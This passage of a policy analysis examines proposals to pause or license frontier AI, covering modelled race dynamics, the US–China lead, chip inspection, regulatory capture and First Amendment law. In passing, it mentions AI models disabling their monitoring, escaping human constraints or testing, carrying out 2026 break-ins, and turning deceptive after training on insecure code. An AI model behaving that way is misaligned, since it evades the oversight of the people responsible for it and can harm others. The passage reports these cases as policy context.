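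A licensing law would partly limit the jump in capability after a pause, because the first new training run would still need permission. The authority could also raise the permitted size of a run in steps. Neither measure would stop outside researchers from discovering better methods, and preventing that would require banning a lot of ordinary computer science.

### How developers use the time

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. Researchers could have learned little from them about controlling a dangerous system. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about both good and bad ways of building AI.

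In Gan's country model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing into safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If it uses the same 12 months only to serve customers, the chance is 71%. More than four-fifths of the reduction in risk therefore comes from the safety work.

These figures are based on the assumption that safety research steadily produces useful knowledge, at a rate that Gan derives from someone else's judgement of how well regulation would work. If researchers lack an idea rather than computing time, a year of research might produce very little. This is a good reason to prefer a conditional pause to one of fixed length, because a developer that wastes the year can't resume under a conditional pause.

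### If only one company stops

In Gan's model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI systems more capable. A faster company is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one destroys the value of all three.

The key equation gives the smallest safety benefit that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay:

*required cut in accumulated danger = number of companies × monthly discount rate + what a month's head start is worth in the race*

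The discount rate lowers the value of a benefit by 0.25% for each month it is delayed. The equation multiplies this rate by three because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. That gives 0.75%, and the race adds 7.5%, so a company accepts a one-month delay only if it cuts the danger by about 8.3%. An authority that set one pace for all three companies would need a cut of only 0.25%, because no company would fall behind another.

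| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last two rows show the pace that best serves the companies' combined interests, ignoring harm to anyone else. If one company alone slows to 0.06%, its rivals slow only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%. Slowing alone achieves 27% of the improvement that the same rule would bring if it bound everyone.

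Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk only partly. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would race even faster.

The model doesn't prove that real companies race because of the prize. Gan assumes that they spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusts how strongly the prize rewards speed until the model produces that figure. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no adjustment can produce it. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10%, although the questions weren't about exactly the same thing. A common rule still has an advantage when the assumed risk is lower. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the rule reduces it to 3.8%.

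### If another country carries on

In Gan's other model, a follower is six months behind a leader. Each month, the follower advances through its own research and also closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap by learning from the leader.

For example, suppose the gap is 10 points, the follower's own research adds 0.3 points a month, and copying closes 10% of the remaining gap each month. The follower gains 1.3 points a month at first, but it has less to copy as the gap narrows, and when 2 points remain it gains only 0.5 a month. Catching a stationary leader therefore takes nearly 15 months, compared with less than eight at the initial speed. For the same reason, Gan's follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that is only six months ahead.

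The results depend heavily on what happens once one country finishes. In Gan's main case, the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both countries. In the alternative case, the other country keeps going and remains dangerous until it finishes too.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the winner ends the danger | Chance if the other country keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
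| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety work | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader's researchers may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety work | 7% | 79% |

The fourth policy resembles Amodei's proposed wait before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. In Gan's main case, this policy is worse than an open race because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. But the follower in the model never slows down in response, and the policy does slightly more good than harm if the danger continues after the first country finishes.

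Gan also tests a 36-month pause that both countries obey. With this pause, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2.3% if the takeoff period would have lasted 18 months at full speed, and 10.3% if it would have lasted 36 months.

The follower accounts for 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points, because its safety research adds knowledge at only half the leader's normal rate. A slower takeoff probably makes this worse by giving the follower more time. Under the model's equations, the leader needs nearly 11 months to finish after the restart, compared with less than four in the faster case. During those months the follower can reach dangerous capabilities by copying, without gaining matching safety knowledge. If the agreement also makes the follower do as much safety research as the leader, the two figures become nearly equal, at 1.6% and 1.5%.

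Most of the important inputs to both models are judgements. The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the rate of growth in computing power and how much slower the follower's safety research would be. No evidence guides the values that the country model gives to national survival and control. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the models show which assumptions a supporter of a pause has to defend.

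### Stopping training, internal use or release

The three designs have different weaknesses:

| What must stop | Jump when the pause ends | Wasted time | Rivals catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Large, because chips and methods accumulate | Possible, though staff can still study existing models | Most exposed, because the leader stands still |
| Internal use for AI research | Smaller, because research continues with older models | Likely, unless the rule also requires safety work | Partly exposed |
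| Release | Little for the developer, but customers may meet a much stronger model all at once | Likely, because staff can go on making models more capable | Least exposed, because rivals have less to copy |

A release pause protects a country's lead best, but it does the least to guard against theft or a model escaping during testing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that such a pause might hardly change the balance between the US and China. If copying American models gives Chinese companies about six months of progress, and American companies hold each new model back for six months longer, the Chinese companies lose about six months of models to learn from.

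A training pause offers the most protection against dangerous new models, but the argument about China also matters most for this design.

### The argument from China

Amodei himself argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects connected to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks put it more strongly, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

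Most estimates of the lead are close to his. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead, because American companies often hold back their strongest models for a while before releasing them.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the smallest on record. This is consistent with the other estimates, since a few points on a test can take months to gain. The gap seems to have grown since then. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely used index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although the index had recently changed its methods.

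China's progress depends on the United States in two ways, the first of which is chips. Chinese companies have rented American chips in South-east Asian data centres, but Washington restricted this in November. Tencent then said its model training would slow, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expect supply to remain a serious constraint.

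Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, which means training on those models' outputs. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that America's advantage in computing power alone should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this in half. An American halt would therefore slow Chinese companies too.

An American halt may now slow Chinese progress less than it once would have. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on what American companies do.

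The follower in Gan's model is much weaker than estimates of China's computing power imply. ChinaTalk puts the US advantage at about 16 to 1 for the leading companies, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the national advantage at about 9 to 1. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. With a sixteenth, its research would run at about a quarter of the leader's speed. In the closest case Gan reports, the follower catches up in about nine months rather than 12.

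On these figures, the United States could probably stop training for a few months without losing its lead, but not for several years. Even the shorter pause would carry risks. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, or that export controls fail.

More evidence may not settle the political argument over whether the United States leads China by enough to pause. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. People also point to Chinese advantages that matter less than they seem to. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. If no lead is ever large enough, concern about China's progress rules out every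 pause.

### Chinese models in American hands

Most leading Chinese AI companies publish their best models for anyone to download, and the models are popular in the United States. A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record.

Models released in other countries limit what an American licence can do about misuse. Suppose an authority refuses to let Larkfield release a model that could help someone attack computer systems. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model six months later, an attacker can download that one and remove its safeguards. 80,000 Hours expects that within months China will match Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic held back because of its hacking ability.

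Congress could forbid American companies to host or sell unlicensed foreign models, but this would mostly affect businesses that obey the law. The House chairs recommended the narrower step of keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A refusal would still give hospitals and software companies about six months to repair weaknesses before attackers got an equivalent model, and it would reduce the chance that Larkfield's own model escapes.

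### Would Beijing agree to a pause?

Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown, calling it part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

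But Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. We can therefore infer little from Beijing's reaction about how it would answer a proposal that bound both countries in the same way.

Chinese officials have also warned about AI. In September the senior security official Chen Yixin wrote about the danger of AI in the hands of hostile forces, which is a fear of foreign governments rather than of losing control of AI. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The two governments therefore have a shared danger to discuss, but China is also relying on AI for economic growth and hasn't promised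 to stop anything.

### What an international pause would need

To pause together, two countries would have to agree on what triggers the pause, such as a model that disables its monitoring or can do most AI research without people. Each would also have to report when one of its models met that condition, which would reveal how advanced the model was.

They would need testers whom both sides trusted. China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes in February 2025. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the Chinese institute mainly represented the country abroad and didn't appear set up to test frontier models.

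The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as an example, specifies the capability level and the dates in advance. The United States and China would pause when AI reached the level of top human experts, in 2035, and restart in 2040.

**A way to check computing power.** Under Plan A, each country declares its chips, and inspectors count them and audit the data centres. Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and a register that gives every advanced chip its own number and records who has it. Very few companies can make these chips, so the register is more practical than it sounds. The register would be less effective if China made more of its own chips outside the system, or if developers could train dangerous models with much less computing power.

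Inspectors would find it harder to check a pause on internal use, because the same chips can serve customers or run AI research. Closer inspection might reveal more commercial and military secrets, which is one reason arms control agreements are rare. Gan's model includes the financial cost of inspections but not this loss of secrecy.

Checking also becomes more urgent as the pause goes on. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so a follower that cheated could catch up in 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. In Gan's main example, the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either country after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works.

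Even these inspections would catch a cheat in time in only 32% of cases. That makes cheating not worthwhile on average, but it would hardly reassure a government that fears a decisive attack. The 19-month figure also assumes milder risks than Gan uses elsewhere. With the catastrophe figures from the rest of the paper, an agreement works only between about the sixth and tenth months, whereas Plan A's pause lasts five years. Before the sixth month, a government would rather let a rival cheat than restart such a dangerous race.

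In Gan's model, a country that discovers another cheating on the agreement restarts its own programme. This punishes the cheat but also brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Belfield proposes cutting off the supply of advanced chips to any country that the international agency hasn't certified. This would be a strong threat against most countries but a weaker one against China, which already can't buy the best American chips. Washington could offer to restore some access in exchange for inspections and withdraw it after a breach. But China would keep the chips it had already received, which would help it catch up faster if the agreement failed. In Gan's analysis, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

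The Toda Peace Institute wants a body that involves the United Nations and has authority beyond any single group of countries to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. China might see such a body as fairer than an American-led one, but it would still depend on the United States and China to let its inspectors in.

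## Would licensing entrench large companies or give officials too much power?

A licensing authority could come to serve the companies it should control, which economists call regulatory capture. Politicians could also use it to punish a company they dislike or to influence its models' outputs. Giving officials wide discretion makes it harder for companies to exploit loopholes but easier for officials to abuse their power.

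### The 2023 case against licensing

In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against one in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They doubted that governments could enforce a licensing law, because malicious developers would ignore it and inspectors would have to monitor more and more data centres as training got cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train. A law limited to the largest models might be easier to enforce, but they expected it to delay the problem by a few years at most.

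They also feared that licences would leave a handful of companies in control of advanced AI. If thousands of apps ran on the same model, attackers could exploit one security flaw in all of them. Employers who used that model to screen job applicants might all reject the same person. Licensed companies would also have more power in policy debates, because they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

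These objections conflict somewhat, since a law that nobody can enforce won't keep many rivals out. Both could still be partly right if honest start-ups obeyed the law and criminals didn't.

Frontier AI development has become concentrated even without a licensing law. In September 2026, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Licensing could make it harder for a third company to catch up.

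### What would compliance cost a small developer?

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that it would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In August he had predicted long queues at a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

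Both sides may have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and two weeks before Amodei published his plan, Anthropic went public in what The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* called the biggest initial offering in history. But a self-interested company can propose a good rule, so it is more useful to ask who would pay for it.

Suppose tests, paperwork and outside reviews cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). That is $60 million over the 36 months the FRONTIER Act uses to measure a company's size.

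| Developer | AI spending | Compliance as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pinmoor, the fictional start-up | $150 million | 40% |
| Smallest company in the Act's "large" tier | $1 billion | 6% |
| Smallest company in its top tier | $10 billion | 0.6% |
| Larkfield | $11 billion | 0.5% |

A rule that treated all four alike could ruin Pinmoor but would barely affect Larkfield. The size tests in the Act and in Anthropic's framework avoid this by sparing small companies the expensive duties. When Sacks first accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, co-founder Jack Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

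Sacks's point about custom models is better than this reply suggests. Suppose Pinmoor downloads a published model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and adapts it for hospitals with a little extra training. Because the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run, the adapted model may be a frontier model and Pinmoor a frontier developer. Pinmoor would have only the lowest tier's fairly light reporting duties, but thousands of businesses might have the same duties. The bill could easily exempt small modifications.

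The bill also charges a fee, but only to large frontier developers. They may not develop or operate a frontier model until they have paid it and filed a yearly statement naming their main owners. This is registration rather than licensing, because officials don't judge whether the company is safe. The fees cover only the cost of registration, whereas ControlAI suggests funding a whole regulator from fees. That would save taxpayers more, but a regulator that depended on a few companies for its budget might hesitate to stop their work.

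The plans that would actually require a license give small companies less protection. ControlAI's plan and the Sanders-Casar bill both set a low compute threshold and make no exception for small companies, so even Pinmoor would need permission for its original model. This would be hard on Pinmoor, but its model is as capable as Larkfield's, and any exemption that helps a start-up compete also lets a potentially dangerous model avoid review.

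### Evidence from other licensed industries

Reason (2023) argued that licensing favours large companies because they can spend more on dealing with officials and can influence the requirements in ways that raise their rivals' costs. Smith, who supports licensing for frontier AI, also warned that sprawling, complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies.

Nuclear power and aviation provide some evidence that licensing can favour established companies. NuScale waited six years for approval. An established manufacturer can sell older products during a wait that long, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell. Boeing was powerful enough to get the 737 MAX exempted from a safety rule. These cases don't show how many competitors licensing has kept out.

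The effect on AI might be smaller, because the cost of chips already excludes most companies from the frontier. Delay could do more harm than fees. If Pinmoor had $30 million left and spent $5 million a month, a six-month wait for a license would use up its money, while Larkfield could keep selling its previous model. A firm deadline for licensing decisions might therefore help small applicants more than a discount on the fee.

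### Who writes the rules and who checks them?

AI companies know most about frontier models, so lawmakers need their advice, but the companies can then shape the rules that bind them. Anthropic has already circulated its own bill. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require developers' safety frameworks to include "widely-accepted" approaches, among them the industry's own. This could spread good methods, but it could also make the leading companies' current practices the legal standard. Stelling and colleagues gave existing frameworks low scores, which is a reason to ask for more than current practice.

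Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to improve the verifiers' work. He argues that no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive, and that verifiers can lose their licences for biased or shoddy work.

But developers may also prefer a lenient verifier. Competition for their business rewards speed and low prices more reliably than strictness, so rigorous verification depends heavily on the government's willingness to revoke lax verifiers' licences.

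The bill protects the yearly audit from conflicts of interest better than it protects the more important check, the verifiers' judgment of whether safety measures are adequate. It bars developers from tying the auditor's pay to the result but has no such rule for verifiers. Officials would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers later. Before licensing a verifier, they would also have to determine that it was independent of the AI industry.

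The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill goes so far that victims could never recover money from a verifier that was merely negligent.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to test a verifier's findings, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence. Lawmakers could go further by having officials assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund, so that Larkfield would have no way to reward a lenient one.

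Sacks has also questioned the independence of METR, which he called "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The post that Townhall quoted didn't explain the connections. METR has sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence in its published work, so it doesn't look like a captured evaluator. But Anthropic chose METR, so Sacks has a reasonable objection to giving METR power over Anthropic's competitors without a public check for conflicts of interest.

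### Could officials punish a company they dislike?

On a podcast released on 7 November 2026, Sacks predicted a federal department that would hold back frontier models until developers had dealt with its concerns. He expected these to include "disinformation and misinformation", and warned that Democrats would build a "surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan that month, has proposed an independent agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns. El-Sayed's plan concerns safety, but Sacks is right that officials could use these powers for other purposes.

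Either party could do this, and the government can begin without a licensing law, as the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June showed. A licensing law with good safeguards could therefore leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now, if it also stopped them from acting through informal channels.

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive has criticised the president. An official who wants to hurt the company could keep asking for more tests instead of refusing its licence. The official could also privately suggest that the model's answers about the president seem unfair, and the file would still contain only reasonable questions about safety.

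The safeguards in the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure wouldn't prevent this, because they assume the government has to act to stop a model, whereas under a licence officials can stop one by doing nothing.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act stop order | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The Secretary must explain the danger. | An official who keeps asking for tests may never have to explain a refusal. |
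| Time limits | The order lapses if the Secretary misses a deadline. | The model stays unreleased if the authority misses one. |
| Burden of proof | The government must support its order with evidence. | The developer must satisfy the authority. |
| Courts | A judge can overturn a final order. | A judge can overturn a refusal, but a delay is harder to challenge. |
| Congress | Committees receive each order within three days. | Committees wouldn't notice a delay unless they received a list of pending applications. |

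A licensing law would need its own versions of these safeguards. It could require the authority to give written reasons for every request for more evidence and to publish how long each company has waited, and it could let a court set a date for the decision. Choosing the deciding officials at random, as the Center for AI Policy has suggested, would also make it harder for a politician to pick a friendly one. None of these measures would require the authority to approve a model it thought was unsafe.

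Officials could also abuse their power by going easy on a friendly company. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general request the verifiers' reports and sue developers for penalties, so California might sue Larkfield even if federal officials ignored its violations. But a state's case would have to wait if the federal government brought its own, so a sympathetic administration could delay the state by filing a weak lawsuit. States also couldn't enforce the emergency orders.

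### Is an AI model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether it would prevent licensing of AI models. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous models and expect a carefully written licensing law to survive a First Amendment challenge.

Mark and Scher think courts probably won't protect a model's weights as speech, because weights are numbers that instruct a machine rather than express an idea to another person. The code that trains a model has a better claim to protection, because engineers write it, read it and discuss it. Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a federal court found that an encryption program's source code was speech. The Supreme Court never considered the case, so the question remains open.

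Courts are more likely to protect a model's output. A person who uses Larkfield's model to draft a political leaflet is still speaking, just as someone who pays for an advertisement is. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would give the model any rights of its own.

Other legal scholars disagree about how far this protection goes. Eugene Volokh notes that the First Amendment can protect even the words of foreign propagandists and dead people, because listeners have a right to receive them. On that reasoning, refusing Larkfield a licence could violate the rights of customers who want to read its model's answers, whoever counts as the speaker. Peter Salib takes nearly the opposite view in his article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*.

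Critics of regulation could also attack the distinction between weights and outputs, since a model can't write anything without its weights. Mark and Scher seem right that a list of numbers isn't much like a conversation, but a judge could agree and still decide that blocking the weights blocks the speech people would create with them. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models strong protection.

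### Licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before anyone hears or reads it, instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of them. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department study, because the government hadn't met the very high standard for such an order.

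A licensing scheme for speech is a milder kind, which Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. It lets people speak once they have permission. Courts can accept this if the scheme has:

1. clear standards for approving or refusing an application;
2. prompt decisions;
3. a right to go to court;
4. a rule that the government must justify a refusal.

The fourth requirement conflicts with AI licensing, which is supposed to make the developer prove that its model is safe. If a court applied the requirement strictly, Larkfield could win when the evidence was inconclusive, and the licence would work much more like a stop order. Congress might reduce the conflict by requiring Larkfield to produce the evidence and the authority to explain to a judge why it isn't good enough. A court might accept that arrangement, but nobody can be sure until one rules on it.

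The first two requirements would also help guard against political abuse. The Center for AI Policy's draft allows an authority to refuse a licence because of a company's "reputation". Such an authority would be more vulnerable in court than one with a published test.

Courts may not demand these procedures for rules unrelated to the content of speech, which probably include a requirement to protect weights from theft. A test of whether Larkfield's model will explain how to grow a virus looks more like a restriction on content. Courts normally strike down such restrictions unless they are narrowly written and serve a compelling public interest.

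Mark and Scher think a rule about biological weapons could survive a court challenge. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even when the support was training in peaceful conflict resolution, and didn't require proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher are less confident about a rule on loss of control, a risk some judges may find too abstract. Since they wrote, the 2026 break-ins by AI models have given the government better evidence.

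They also suggest basing safety tests on companies' own frameworks, to show judges that the rules target specific dangers. This might help in court, but it would increase the risk of regulatory capture.

Critics also argue, with good reason, that safety training can change a model in unexpected ways. Researchers have trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also worsen some political biases. A rule about viruses might therefore change the answers Larkfield's model gives about elections, even if no official intended it. A direct demand to change those answers would be much harder to defend in court, but Larkfield would need proof that someone had made it.

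### Secret research

Some people want the government to classify dangerous AI research as well as license models. Licensing alone lets outside researchers keep publishing better training methods, and classification would address that. The usual precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone discovers it, even someone outside the government.

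Mark and Scher expect classification to be harder to defend in court than licensing. Stopping a scientist from publishing a paper is a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That would be difficult for a paper on a more efficient training method, because the harm might be a dangerous model becoming cheaper in two years, which is hard to call immediate.

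In 1979, the US government persuaded a court to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional. AI methods would be even harder to keep secret, because researchers can share them online and others can try them on ordinary computers.

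### How much can Congress delegate?

An agency can license AI models only if Congress gives it the power. Congress can leave the details to officials, but it must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law.

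Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to run a general licensing scheme for frontier models. An executive order based on older laws, such as the Defense Production Act, would carry a high risk of defeat in court. Congress should say clearly in a new law that the agency may block training or release, though it wouldn't have to write every test into the law.

The agency would then have to write its rules, which could take longer than a model stays at the frontier. The White House can review a major rule for up to 90 days before the public sees it. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer the comments.

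Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. The FRONTIER Act does so only in part. Its 180-day deadline for writing the main rules may be short enough to remove the need for White House review, but the act keeps the normal procedure for public comments.

The comments are worth keeping because they let Pinmoor object to a requirement that only Larkfield can afford, and let civil liberties groups object to one that officials could use for censorship. If a new danger is too urgent to wait for comments, Congress could let the agency issue a temporary rule at once and collect comments while it is in force, but require a final version within a few months.
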